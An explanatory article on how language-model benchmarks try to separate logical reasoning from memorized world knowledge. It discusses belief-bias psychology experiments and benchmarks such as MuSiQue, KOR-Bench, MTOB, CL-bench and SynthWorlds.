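# Separating logical reasoning from world knowledge in language-model evaluation

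## Why a correct answer may not show reasoning

Training on a very large body of text gives a language model a great deal of information about the world and some ability to draw conclusions from statements that a user supplies. Researchers try to measure that ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. But a model that already has the relevant information can often answer correctly without drawing any conclusion. Separating logical reasoning from world knowledge means designing tests on which remembering and reasoning lead to different answers, or on which there is nothing useful to remember.

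*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of questions that take two to four steps to answer. One of them, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", combines two simpler questions: who was the first president (Sam Nujoma), and who succeeded Sam Nujoma (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Each question comes with twenty paragraphs of text, and the facts needed for the answer are spread among them. A model could answer correctly by finding the two relevant paragraphs and combining their facts, by recalling the name from an encyclopedia article in its training data without using the paragraphs, or by reading the first fact and recalling the second. All three methods earn the same mark, and averaging the marks over thousands of questions does not distinguish them.

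Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It does not include what the model learns from the prompt, which is the text it receives along with the question. A premise is a statement that the model must take as given when it answers. If someone edited the Namibian paragraphs to name a different successor, the prompt would contradict the model's parametric knowledge. This is called a knowledge conflict.

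### Validity and plausibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises themselves need not be true. Plausibility is how well a statement agrees with what people believe about the world. The two properties are independent, so an argument can have either one without the other, as these four syllogisms (arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises) show.

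| Argument | Correct verdict | Verdict from plausibility alone |
|---|---|---|
| All mammals breathe air. Whales are mammals. So whales breathe air. | Valid | Valid |
| All mammals live on land. Whales are mammals. So whales live on land. | Valid | Invalid |
| All mammals breathe air. Whales breathe air. So whales are mammals. | Invalid | Valid |
| All mammals breathe air. Lizards breathe air. So lizards are mammals. | Invalid | Invalid |

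The two whale-and-air arguments both end in a true statement, but the conclusion follows from the premises only in the first. The second is invalid because it has the same form as the argument about lizards, which breathe air but are not mammals.

Suppose a model ignores the premises and calls an argument valid whenever the conclusion is believable. It gets the first and last arguments right, so on a test made up only of such cases it would score 100%, the same as a perfect logician. Only the two middle arguments, which it gets wrong, distinguish it from a perfect logician. On a test with equal numbers of all four kinds, the model would score 50%, which looks like guessing even though its answers are systematic. A single average is therefore a poor summary even of a well-balanced test.

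The mixed cases also differ from each other in a way that matters for test design. A valid argument with a false conclusion must contain at least one false premise, here the claim that all mammals live on land. To judge the argument correctly, a model has to accept a premise that contradicts its parametric knowledge. In the invalid argument about whales, every sentence is true, so the model doesn't have to accept anything false, and the only risk is that it mistakes a true conclusion for a proven one.

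### The same problem in people

Psychologists met this difficulty long before language models existed, because people also bring knowledge to a test. People tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this tendency "belief bias", and language-model researchers usually call it a "content effect". Evans, Barston and Pollard made the classic measurement in three experiments with students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England, reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983).

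In most of the conditions, participants read short prose passages with two premises embedded in each. One passage stated that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. Participants then judged whether it follows that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. Most people believe that conclusion, but it does not follow, because every highly trained dog could still be a police dog. The premises do imply that some police dogs are not highly trained, which people find hard to believe. By swapping the order of the terms, the experimenters could make a believable conclusion unbelievable without changing the topic. A separate group of 32 people rated the conclusions to confirm that they differed in believability. The instructions were to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

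The figures below are the percentages of cases in which participants accepted the conclusion. A perfect reasoner would accept 100% in the two valid columns and 0% in the two invalid ones.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

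In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions were valid. The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when the two disagreed. A researcher who had used only cases where they agreed would have concluded that the students were excellent at logic.

Evans and colleagues also ruled out some simple explanations for the bias. It persisted when one group saw only the premises, without the surrounding prose, and when stronger instructions in the third experiment stressed that only the information in the passage counted. Logic and belief seem to have competed within each person, rather than some participants being logical and others biased. In the third experiment, people who accepted one valid but unbelievable argument were hardly more likely than the others to accept a second. Both logic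 and belief had large effects, so the students could reason, but their correct answers did not prove that they had.

Researchers disagree about how much of this should count as error. A later paper by Evans and colleagues, *Uncertain deduction* (2015), argued that reasoning from assumed premises generally takes special training, and that high error rates among untrained people are no surprise. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, object to the contrast between being logical and being swayed by belief, which probability-based theories of reasoning do not need. These are fair points about human rationality, and in daily life it is usually sensible to use everything one knows. But whatever the influence of belief is called, a test can detect it only by varying believability separately from validity.

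### Refusing the premise

A person can also fail a reasoning test by declining to take part. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, many of whom had never been to school. In *The Making of Mind*, he describes giving them two kinds of syllogism. One kind drew on familiar experience: cotton grows well where it is hot and dry, England is cold and damp, so can cotton grow there? The other was about things they had never seen: in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, so what color are the bears there?

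Unschooled villagers often hesitated over the syllogism about cotton and almost entirely refused to answer the one about bears. A 37-year-old man said, "We always speak only of what we see", and added that only someone who had been there could answer. Others replaced the premise with their own knowledge, such as that there are different kinds of bears. Villagers with a little schooling drew the expected conclusions at once, whether or not the premises were true. Luria concluded that the unschooled group could reason well about matters that directly concerned them but had not learned to use syllogisms to make inferences.

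The cotton question has the same weakness as the one about Namibia. *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms* (Hawkins, Pea and colleagues, 1984) pointed out that the villagers who got it right could have relied on what they knew about growing cotton. They could not answer the bear question from experience, but someone who refuses to vouch for its premise may still be able to reason from it. Later evidence suggests that such refusals explain much of the failure on questions like this. *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (2005) tested illiterate adults and adults with limited schooling on similar problems. With a minimal prompt, both groups relied on experience. When told to think of the premises as being about a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises.

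Hawkins and colleagues tested 40 children aged four and five on three kinds of problem. In the first kind, the premises agreed with what children know. For example, a child heard that bears have big teeth and that animals with big teeth can't read, and then had to say whether a bear could read a book. In the second kind, the premises contradicted what children know, and in the third, they described invented creatures such as bangas and merds. Out of eight problems of each kind, the children got about 7.5 right when the premises agreed with their knowledge, 5.8 when the creatures were invented and 1.0 when the premises contradicted their knowledge. Guessing would have produced about four, since the questions were yes-or-no. A score of one means that the children were consistently answering from what they knew about real animals instead of from the premises.

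The experimenters also asked each child to explain every answer. When children appealed to the premises, 112 of their 115 answers were correct. When they appealed to practical knowledge, 365 answers were correct and 320 were wrong. Correct answers that children justified with practical knowledge therefore outnumbered those they justified with the premises by more than three to one. Scoring only the yes-or-no answers would have credited all of these correct answers to logic.

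Children also did better on the eight problems about invented creatures when those came first. They got 7.5 right, against 4.4 for children who began with premises that contradicted their knowledge. Dias and Harris (1988), in *The Effect of Make-Believe Play on Deductive Reasoning*, tested the influence of framing more directly in four experiments with children aged four to six, presenting some problems in the ordinary way and others as part of a game of make-believe with toys. The children did better in the game, particularly when the premises were contrary to fact. The later experiments showed that the improvement came from the pretending rather than from seeing the toys. Dias and Harris, in *REALITY OR FANTASY*, report the same advantage for make-believe in three further experiments.

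The problems had the same logic inside and outside the game, so the gain cannot have come from easier inferences. The children had some ability that the ordinary presentation did not bring out. A wrong answer therefore need not come from an inability to reason, just as a right answer to the Namibian question need not come from reasoning. Evaluators have to consider both possibilities with language models. A model may fail on a false premise because it cannot follow the inference or because it does not treat the premise as something to reason from.

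### How a benchmark stops needing its documents

One possible remedy is to discard every question that a model can answer from memory. Trivedi and colleagues did something close to this when they built MuSiQue, though their main concern was a different shortcut, in which a model skips the early steps of a question and goes directly to the last. If the steps are independent and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, it gets all *k* steps right with probability of at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Suppose the model can also answer the final step without the earlier results, with probability *r*, which does not shrink as the question gets longer. With *p* at 0.9 and four steps, working through every step succeeds about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is more likely to produce the right answer. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted questions for which *r* is smaller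 than *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. The same arithmetic applies to memory, since recalling a final answer is no harder when a question has four steps than when it has two.

To get such questions, the designers trained models to attempt the component questions with some information missing, and discarded those the models could still answer. For opening steps, they withheld the paragraphs. For final steps, they provided the paragraphs but withheld the answer to the preceding step. They did not separately check whether a model could answer the final steps without the paragraphs, on the grounds that their other filter already removed some of those questions. The finished set contained about 25,000 composed questions.

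Such a filter tests the questions against one particular model, so a question that passes may still be easy for a model with more stored knowledge to answer from memory. MuSiQue's filter used Longformer, a small system by later standards. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 MuSiQue questions to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B closed-book, meaning without any supporting text. The model scored 26.1 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 48.6 with the best of the search systems they tried for finding relevant passages. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, a benchmark that replaces real names with invented ones, cite the closed-book score as an example of how a curated test becomes less informative over time.

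Stronger models have raised closed-book scores. In tests reported in *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 21.7 on MuSiQue and GPT-5 scored 37.6. When GPT-5 had a search system, it often supplied linking names that the search had never found. Closed-book scores can be even higher on older benchmarks, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 47.3 closed-book on HotpotQA, an earlier set of two-step questions drawn from Wikipedia.

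A model can make inferences from remembered facts, so the closed-book score is not the share of answers that involved no reasoning. A model might remember separately that Nujoma was the first president and that Pohamba followed Nujoma, and combine the two facts in a small inference. It might also make a lucky guess, since "pound sterling" is a good bet for any question about British currency. The score does show that the documents were unnecessary for many questions, so a high score with the documents is weak evidence that a model used them. Filtering the questions again with a newer model helps for a while. *ChainCheck* (2026), a test of whether models can tell when evidence is sufficient, excludes the questions that its reference model answers without passages, and acknowledges that this reduces the use of stored knowledge without eliminating it.

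### Four ways to separate reasoning from recall

Instead of chasing what each new model happens to know, evaluators can change the questions so that knowing the answer in advance is impossible or unhelpful. They do this in four main ways:

- **Supply the knowledge.** The prompt contains a rule book, a body of rules or facts meant to be sufficient for answering the question.
- **Replace the names.** Invented people and places stand in for real ones while the relations among them stay the same, so that in Gu and colleagues' benchmark Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent.
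- **Contradict the facts.** The premises or the conclusion are false in the real world, so that a model answering from memory gives a different answer from one that follows the argument.
- **Change the rules.** A familiar task keeps its general procedure but runs under unfamiliar conditions, as when Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, had models add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10.

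None of these removes all background knowledge. A model still has to know the language of the question, and it usually needs a good deal of common sense. Gu and colleagues use invented names, which are meant to make facts about named entities useless, but they deliberately keep general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors.

General knowledge can still give away the answer when a problem is about invented creatures. Children who did not begin with such problems rarely explained their answers from the premises. They did so only 16 times for the invented creatures, and 12 of those explanations were for the same two problems. One asked whether godes can dance, given that godes have skinny legs and that animals with skinny legs can't dance. The other made a similar link between ugly toes and jumping. Hawkins and colleagues noticed only afterwards that both links make some everyday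 sense, so a child could have reached the right answer by thinking about legs and toes, without relying on the stated rule.

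## Tests that supply their own rules and facts

A rule book may be a single line defining a new arithmetic symbol or a long document on the laws of an imaginary country. The evaluator writes it, then writes questions that can be answered from it alone. Both go in the prompt, and the evaluator scores the reply against an answer key that follows from the rules. If the rules are new, the model cannot have memorized the answer. A wrong answer also cannot be due to a missing fact, provided the rules contain everything needed.

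It is hard to supply every fact that a question depends on. Suppose that in an invented board game, a player who lands on a red square misses a turn, and the question is whether Ana can move again after landing on a crimson one. Answering requires knowing that crimson is a shade of red, which a rule book would not normally mention. No rule book could list every fact of this kind, so designers have to decide how much outside knowledge to allow.

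### Open books and closed worlds

OpenBookQA deliberately requires some knowledge that it does not supply. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues introduced it in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018), modeling it on exams in which students may consult a textbook. Their book was a list of 1,326 elementary science facts, and they wrote nearly 6,000 multiple-choice questions around it. The book includes the fact that metals conduct electricity, but not the fact that a suit of armor is metal. Models have to supply the second fact themselves, because the designers wanted to test whether they could combine a stated fact with common sense.

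This makes a wrong answer hard to interpret. The model may have overlooked the relevant fact, known nothing about armor, or failed to combine the two. A right answer is also ambiguous, because any large body of training text repeatedly states that metals are conductive.

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson described RuleTaker in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). A program generated small collections of facts and rules in simple English, along with statements to mark true or false. A collection in this style might be: "Anne is kind. Bob is cold. All kind people are green. Anyone who is green and not cold is round." The statement "Anne is round" would be true. Anne is green because she is kind, and she counts as not cold because none of the facts or rules make her cold.

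The step about Anne not being cold relies on the closed-world assumption, under which anything that cannot be derived from the rule book is false. The same assumption makes "Bob is kind" false. Without it, the rule book would not settle whether Anne is cold, whether Bob is kind, or whether Anne is round. People read train timetables under this assumption. If a timetable lists no train at 3:15, they conclude that there isn't one. They don't usually read descriptions of people that way, and someone who knew only that Bob was cold would decline to say whether he was kind.

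The assumption helps test designers because it gives every statement a definite answer that a program can compute and no outside fact can change. But the convention is unusual, and the model must know about it. A model that replies "unknown" about Bob's kindness may have reasoned correctly without the assumption. Clark and colleagues dealt with this by training their models on many generated examples, after which the models got about 99% of new ones right. This showed that a network could learn the procedure from practice, but it didn't test whether a general-purpose model can learn unfamiliar rules and apply them immediately.

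### KOR-Bench

*KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) is designed to test "knowledge-orthogonal reasoning", meaning reasoning that is independent of world knowledge. The benchmark has five categories, each with 25 rules and 10 questions per rule, for a total of 1,250 questions. A rule can be one equation or several pages of text.

- **Operation:** new mathematical symbols with definitions.
- **Logic:** material from logic textbooks with altered symbols and definitions.
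- **Cipher:** methods of encryption with changed tables or steps.
- **Puzzle:** sudoku, word ladders, minesweeper and similar games.
- **Counterfactual:** descriptions of fictional worlds, with questions whose answers differ from those in real life.

One of the invented operators is a circle, defined as A○B = (A + 3B) × (A + B). So 2○5 = (2 + 15) × (2 + 5) = 119. Order matters, because 5○2 = (5 + 6) × (5 + 2) = 77. No one could have memorized these results, but computing them still requires knowing how to multiply. A question can also give the result and ask for one of the inputs. If x○1 = 35 and x is positive, then (x + 3)(x + 1) = 35, so x = 4. Solving this takes some algebra that the definition does not supply. Ma and colleagues found that models were worse at problems with unknowns than at straightforward calculation. Other operators in the set involve integrals and matrices.

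The benchmark therefore does not do without background knowledge, and its formal definition allows for this. The definition uses K for knowledge from training (leaving out common sense), R for the rule, Q for the question and A for the answer. P(Q→A | R, K) is the strength of belief that A answers Q, given both the rule and the background knowledge. P(Q→A | R) is the same thing given the rule alone, and P(Q→A | K) given the background knowledge alone. The effect of background knowledge is then

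β = [P(Q→A | R, K) − P(Q→A | R)] / P(Q→A | R).

Suppose the rule alone supports the right answer with a strength of 0.80. If background knowledge raises this to 0.82, β is 0.02/0.80, or 0.025. If it lowers the figure to 0.40, because the rule contradicts something the model has learned, β is −0.5. A task counts as knowledge-orthogonal if the rule is self-contained, if the rule matters far more than background knowledge does, and if β is at most a very small positive number, which means background knowledge may hinder the model but may hardly help it.

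Ma and colleagues don't make clear how much knowledge may interfere with a task. They allow β to fall almost to −1, but they also require P(Q→A | R, K) to be approximately equal to P(Q→A | R), which is true only when β is near zero. A task on which knowledge halves the chance of success therefore meets the first condition but not the second.

A more serious difficulty with measuring β is that nobody can observe P(Q→A | R), because no model has the rule without background knowledge. A model learns about the world in the same training that teaches it to read, and a model without that knowledge could not understand the rule. The other two quantities are easier to estimate, since a model's ordinary score approximates P(Q→A | R, K) and its score on the questions without the rules approximates P(Q→A | K). Evaluators can therefore check whether the rule matters far more than background knowledge,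 even though they cannot measure β itself.

OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest overall score in the original tests, at 72.88%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.96% and GPT-4o 58.00%. These 2024 models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly useful for comparing the categories. O1-preview got 92.80% of the counterfactual questions right and 36.80% of the puzzles.

Part of that spread comes from how much work remains after a model understands the rule. When Ma and colleagues broke five of the hardest ciphers into single steps, models made few mistakes in dividing text into blocks or converting it to another code, but they failed nearly every time at rotating a grid or filling it in a prescribed order. A model can understand an instruction to rotate a grid and still lose track of where the letters end up, so evaluators can't tell from a wrong final answer whether it misread the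 rule or made a mistake in applying it.

For the counterfactual questions, the researchers also counted "real-life answers", the options that would be correct outside the story. O1-preview gave real-life answers to 5.20% of these questions and got 7.20% wrong in total, so nearly three-quarters of its errors were real-life answers. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have made that share about a third. No chat model gave real-life answers more than 15% of the time, but the rate reached 36.8% among base models, which have not been further trained to act as assistants.

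### Taking the rules away

In another experiment, 16 models attempted the questions with no rules, and then with three solved examples instead of the rules. GPT-4o's scores, in percent, were as follows.

| Category | Rule supplied | Question only | Three solved examples, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 86.0 | 12.8 | 24.8 |
| Logic | 52.4 | 27.2 | 43.2 |
| Cipher | 42.8 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Puzzle | 16.8 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
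| Counterfactual | 92.0 | 9.2 | 60.4 |
| Overall | 58.0 | 12.6 | 29.9 |

The operator and cipher questions work as intended. Without a symbol's definition, a model has little information to work from, and GPT-4o gets most of the operator questions wrong. It does better on the logic questions, 60% of which are multiple choice, so guesses are sometimes right.

Providing the rule raised puzzle scores only slightly, from 12.8% to 16.8% for GPT-4o and from 7.2% to 10.4% for Qwen2.5-72B. Most of the rules are familiar ones, such as those of sudoku, which language models have presumably already learned. The puzzles are difficult because they require search. They may be a good test of reasoning, but not of reasoning from a new rule, by the benchmark's own definition.

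Some puzzles also need knowledge that the rule book leaves out. In a word ladder, the player changes one word into another, one letter at a time, and every step must be a valid word. For one puzzle, the answer key gives five steps from HEAD to TALE, by way of HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. But HEAD, HELD, HELE, HALE, TALE takes only four, if "hele" counts. Large dictionaries list it as an old verb meaning to hide. The rules don't specify a dictionary, so a model with a bigger vocabulary could be marked wrong for finding a shorter path.

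The counterfactual questions have a different weakness. Their settings include Pokémon, Harry Potter, Star Wars and SpongeBob SquarePants, which people have written about extensively online. One item provides roughly twenty statements about the Japanese series *Attack on Titan*, including that a very cold mineral called Iceburst Stone is valuable for preserving things. The question is how best to preserve food for long periods, and the options are refrigeration, heating, Iceburst Stone and burial. A model trained on text about the series might pick the stone without relying on the statements.

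The experiment without rules does not remove this worry. GPT-4o got only 9.2% of the counterfactual questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, but that does not show that it lacked knowledge of the stories. It gave the real-life answer 81.6% of the time, which is sensible when a question like the one about food does not mention *Attack on Titan*. To test for knowledge of the stories, the researchers would have had to name the series and withhold the statements.

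The trial with three solved examples comes closer to doing so. GPT-4o's score on the counterfactual questions rose to 60.4%. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model inferring the rule from the examples. That would make sense for an operator, because three worked calculations might reveal the formula. But a description of a fictional world is mostly a list of separate facts, and three answers about other parts of the story do not reveal what preserves food. The examples can reveal that the answers come from a story, and the model could then recall that story from training or choose whichever option sounds made up. This would help explain why GPT-4o gained 51 points here but only 12 on the operators, whose rules can be worked out from examples.

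GPT-4o scored 92.0% with the supplied text, so the text still made a difference. But the task may mainly involve finding the right sentence. Gemma-2-2b, a very small model, answered 83.2% of the counterfactual questions correctly but 19.2% of the operator questions.

Ma and colleagues also cite a correlation as evidence that KOR-Bench measures reasoning. Across 21 models, its scores tracked scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with many calculation problems, more closely than scores on the other benchmarks they compared. But they also list MMLU-Pro among the tests that depend on knowledge. The correlation is weak evidence of what either test measures, because the 21 models ranged widely in size and larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

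### A grammar book and an invented statute

Writing new rules is laborious, so researchers can instead use a real rule book that models are unlikely to have seen. Tanzer and colleagues did this in *Machine Translation from One Book* (MTOB, 2024). The model translates between English and Kalamang, a Papuan language with almost no presence on the web, using a grammar of Kalamang. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on storing long prompts compactly, describes the materials as also including a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. Researchers can supply the whole grammar or shorter selections of about 50,000 or 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

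Kalamang is useful for this purpose only while it remains obscure. *SIEVE* (2026), which uses MTOB to test a way of training a text's contents into a model's weights, prints no sample questions, to keep them from leaking into training data.

A grammar book contains both explanations of how a language works and example sentences with translations, so a model that translates better with the book in its prompt has not necessarily learned the grammar. One example consists, word for word, of "dog", a marker, "fish" with an object ending, and "bite", and is translated as "The dog has bitten the fish." A reader could learn that the verb comes last from an explanation or from a few such sentences.

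In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) gave models either the book's translated sentences or its explanations. The sentences produced almost all of the improvement. The models did learn from the supplied text rather than rely on recall, but they seem to have imitated examples more than they applied stated rules. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern on KOR-Bench's operators, where the definition helped far more than three worked examples. Supplying a rule book guarantees neither kind of learning, and removing parts of the book is the only way to tell which has taken place.

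Law seems better suited to such tests, because a statute is already a set of rules. But real statutes appear in models' training data, and models often learn them imperfectly. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, found that GPT-3 had flawed knowledge of the United States Code, and they knew of no way to determine how much that knowledge affected its answers. If a model misapplies a section of tax law included in the prompt, the cause may be bad reasoning or a garbled version of the section learned in training.

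To remove this ambiguity, they wrote a program that generates statutes in which invented terms are defined only by other invented terms. Each statute has numbered subsections and paragraphs, like federal law. The program varies the number of layers of definition (depth) and the number of terms in each definition (width). A statute two layers deep and two terms wide might define a blicket as any dax or fep, a dax as any wug or tove, and a fep as any zib or mip. The model is then given one fact, such as that Alice is a zib, and has to decide whether a particular subsection applies to her. In this example, the subsection defining a fep applies to Alice, but the one defining a dax does not.

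GPT-3, now long obsolete, struggled with these statutes, although they were much simpler than many sections of the actual code. Incorrect recall could not explain errors about invented terms, so a poor memory of the law cannot have been the model's only problem.

### CL-bench

The statutes contain little besides their logical structure, and people rarely work from documents like that. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University had specialists write long, realistic documents full of information that models were unlikely to have seen. They call the ability to use such material "context learning". The benchmark has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, each of which is a document or set of documents. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert work.

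The specialists invented some of the new knowledge, such as a fictional country's legal system and its precedents. They also altered real material, for example by changing historical events or scientific definitions, and chose recent, highly specialized material, such as the manual for a newly released product. A product manual gives less protection than a fictional precedent because it may be in the next model's training data, while the precedent stays unknown until someone publishes it.

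In one task, the model works for a fictional drone company and has the documentation for its software. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the safe procedure it offered instead left out a required airspace request, the drone's number and its destination, all of which were in the prompt. It met two of the four requirements and failed the task.

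Most tasks have many more requirements than that, with an average of 16.6. Each requirement is a yes-or-no question about the response, which another language model answers. A response solves a task only if it satisfies every requirement. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the most of the ten models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the ten models averaged 17.2%.

A model with a solving rate of 24% may still get most things right in most responses. If it had a 92% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements, and the chances were independent, it would meet all 17 only 24% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Also, not every failure is a failure to learn. About 35% of GPT-5.1's unsuccessful responses contained a formatting error, often alongside more substantial mistakes. Dou and colleagues judged that 55% of these responses overlooked something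 in the context and 62% misapplied it.

Strict scoring also limits the evidence that the tasks require the documents. When Dou and colleagues withheld the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, which shows that whole solutions do not come from memory. But the model may still have met many individual requirements from memory. By the same arithmetic, a model that could meet three-quarters of the requirements this way would still solve fewer than 1% of tasks with 17 requirements. At least one requirement concerns a matter of public record, the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page describes the benchmark as measuring learning from context "rather than recall of memorized facts". That description is fair for complete tasks, but counting the individual requirements that models meet without the documents would be a stronger check.

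Later work supports the designers' claim that the contexts are sufficient. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced some 17,500 requirements back to the tasks and contexts. It found a basis for 95.5% of them and classed 0.4% as impossible to derive. Most of the rest were too brief to judge. Because missing one requirement fails a task, the underivable ones can cause some failures, but they cannot account for a failure rate above 75%.

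Scores vary widely with what a task demands. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of tasks that involved looking up and applying legal or regulatory provisions. Giving legal advice was harder for all the models, since it means deciding which facts and principles matter before applying any of them. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks built on new mathematical systems. As a group, the models did worst, averaging about 12%, on tasks where they had to discover a rule that the supplied material did not state, either by working out a law from experimental data or by operating within a simulated environment.

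Later papers have reported both higher and lower scores. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), GPT-5.1 solved 21.1% of the tasks unaided and 25.8% after an automated procedure extracted written instructions from each context. The same procedure raised GPT-4.1's score from 11.1% to 16.5%. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* found that twelve existing methods did little better than putting the whole context in the prompt. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which tests a way of shortening prompts, reported that with full contexts the newer GPT-5.4 solved only 3.73% of the tasks and a Gemini Pro model solved 6.56%.

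The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. *Shapley Context Pruning* used GPT-5.4 as the judge, where Dou and colleagues had used GPT-5.1, and it attributes the low scores to formatting errors and possibly to a stricter judge. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's verdicts agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time. But if two judges disagree about one task in ten, the solving rate can shift by up to ten points, which is a lot when the best score is 23.7%. Scores on CL-bench are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge.

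The same group has since built a companion test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), with 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and workout logs. In one task, the model reads a long, rambling chat about a book club dinner and has to work out the final date, the place and who organized it. GPT-5.4 did best, solving 19.3% of the tasks, and the average across ten models was 13.8%. The models often lost track of who was who in group chats. Longer contexts were not much harder than shorter ones, so length alone does not explain the difficulty.

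A model is unlikely to have memorized the plans of a particular book club, but to understand the chat, it needs to know how people make plans, what a joke looks like and when "maybe" means no. The designers state that the context contains all the new information a task needs. The rest is common sense. OpenBookQA also left some common sense unstated, such as the fact that armor is metal, but understanding the chat requires far more of it.

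## Replacing real names with invented ones

Instead of writing new material, an evaluator can take a text about real people and places and change the names. Here is a short passage about the American athlete Jesse Owens:

> Jesse Owens was born in 1913 and studied at Ohio State University in Ohio. At the 1936 Olympic Games in Berlin, he won four gold medals, three in individual events and one in a relay.

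Many models could say how many gold medals Owens won in Berlin without reading this. The evaluator could change "four" to "six" and keep the name, but that would create a knowledge conflict, and a model that answered "four" might simply have disbelieved the passage. Changing the names as well avoids the problem:

> Tavin Morrel was born in 1921 and studied at Velland State University in Velland. At the 1947 Corran Games in Destry, he won six gold medals, five in individual events and one in a relay.

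The model has no stored facts about an invented name like Tavin Morrel that could supply the answer or contradict the passage, so it has to rely on the text.

The replacements have to fit together, or the new passage will pose a different problem from the old one. Each invented name has to suit what it names, such as a person or a city. Ohio State University takes its name from its state, so the invented university has to take its name from the invented state. Otherwise a reader could guess the state from the university in one version but not in the other. The medals still have to add up, so if the total rises to six and the text mentions one relay medal, the individual events must account for five. The athlete also has to be born long enough before the Games to compete in them.

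Only some answers change between the two versions. The Games took place 23 years after Owens was born and 26 years after Morrel was, but both answers come from subtracting the birth year from the year of the Games. The number of relay medals is one in both versions.

### Replacing statements with letters

An evaluator who also wants to remove general knowledge, such as what a relay is, can replace whole statements with letters. In *Disentangling Logic*, Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for a benchmark called ContextHub. They generated 256 logical templates and filled each one with meaningless strings of letters and also with sentences on topics such as geography, health and religion. They left out history because models could often answer those questions from known facts.

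Hua and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same paper includes one easy template in both forms. In the letter version, the premises are that (vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz and that ybyz is false, and the question is whether caunc is true or false. The answer is "false", because if caunc were true, ybyz would be true. In the geography version, the premises are that land will have tall, steep mountains if it has risen significantly or if powerful erosion has shaped it, and that a certain area has no such mountains. The question is whether one can determine if powerful erosion has shaped the area.

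GPT-4o scored 100 on the easiest deductive problems when they were written in letters, and between 67 and 90, depending on the topic, when they were written in words. On the hardest problems, it scored 84 in letters and 40 to 53 in words. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did better in words at the second of the four difficulty levels, scoring 66 to 77, compared with 52 in letters. Hua and colleagues concluded that stronger models tend to do better on abstract logic, while smaller ones rely on cues from the context, though all these models are now old.

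GPT-4o's lower scores on the worded problems need not come from stored knowledge, though. Replacing content with letters removes the influence of knowledge, but it also removes much of the reading, because the model is given a formula that it would otherwise have to work out from the prose. The geography example has other problems. Someone who knows geology may resist its premise, because erosion wears mountains down as well as carving them. The example also asks whether one can determine something, which is not quite the same as asking whether it is true.

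LINGOLY-TOO, by Khouja, Korgul and colleagues (2025), hides familiar content without reducing a problem to a formula. It uses puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which solvers work out the rules of a language from a few translated examples. The designers re-spell the words by systematically swapping letters, which preserves the patterns but makes a model that has seen the language in training much less likely to recognize it. Models did worse on the re-spelled puzzles than on the originals.

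### SynthWorlds

Gu and colleagues replaced the names throughout a network of documents to build SynthWorlds, a benchmark with two parallel bodies of text. One describes real people, places and organizations, and the other describes invented ones with the same relations to each other.

The facts come from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver". A program starts from popular entities, follows their links outward and keeps only the densely connected part of what it finds. Some relations, such as location, are far more common than others. To add variety, the program picks each relation with a probability proportional to *n*<sup>0.4</sup>, where *n* is the number of links it has. A relation with 100 links is then only about six times as likely to be picked as one with a single link.

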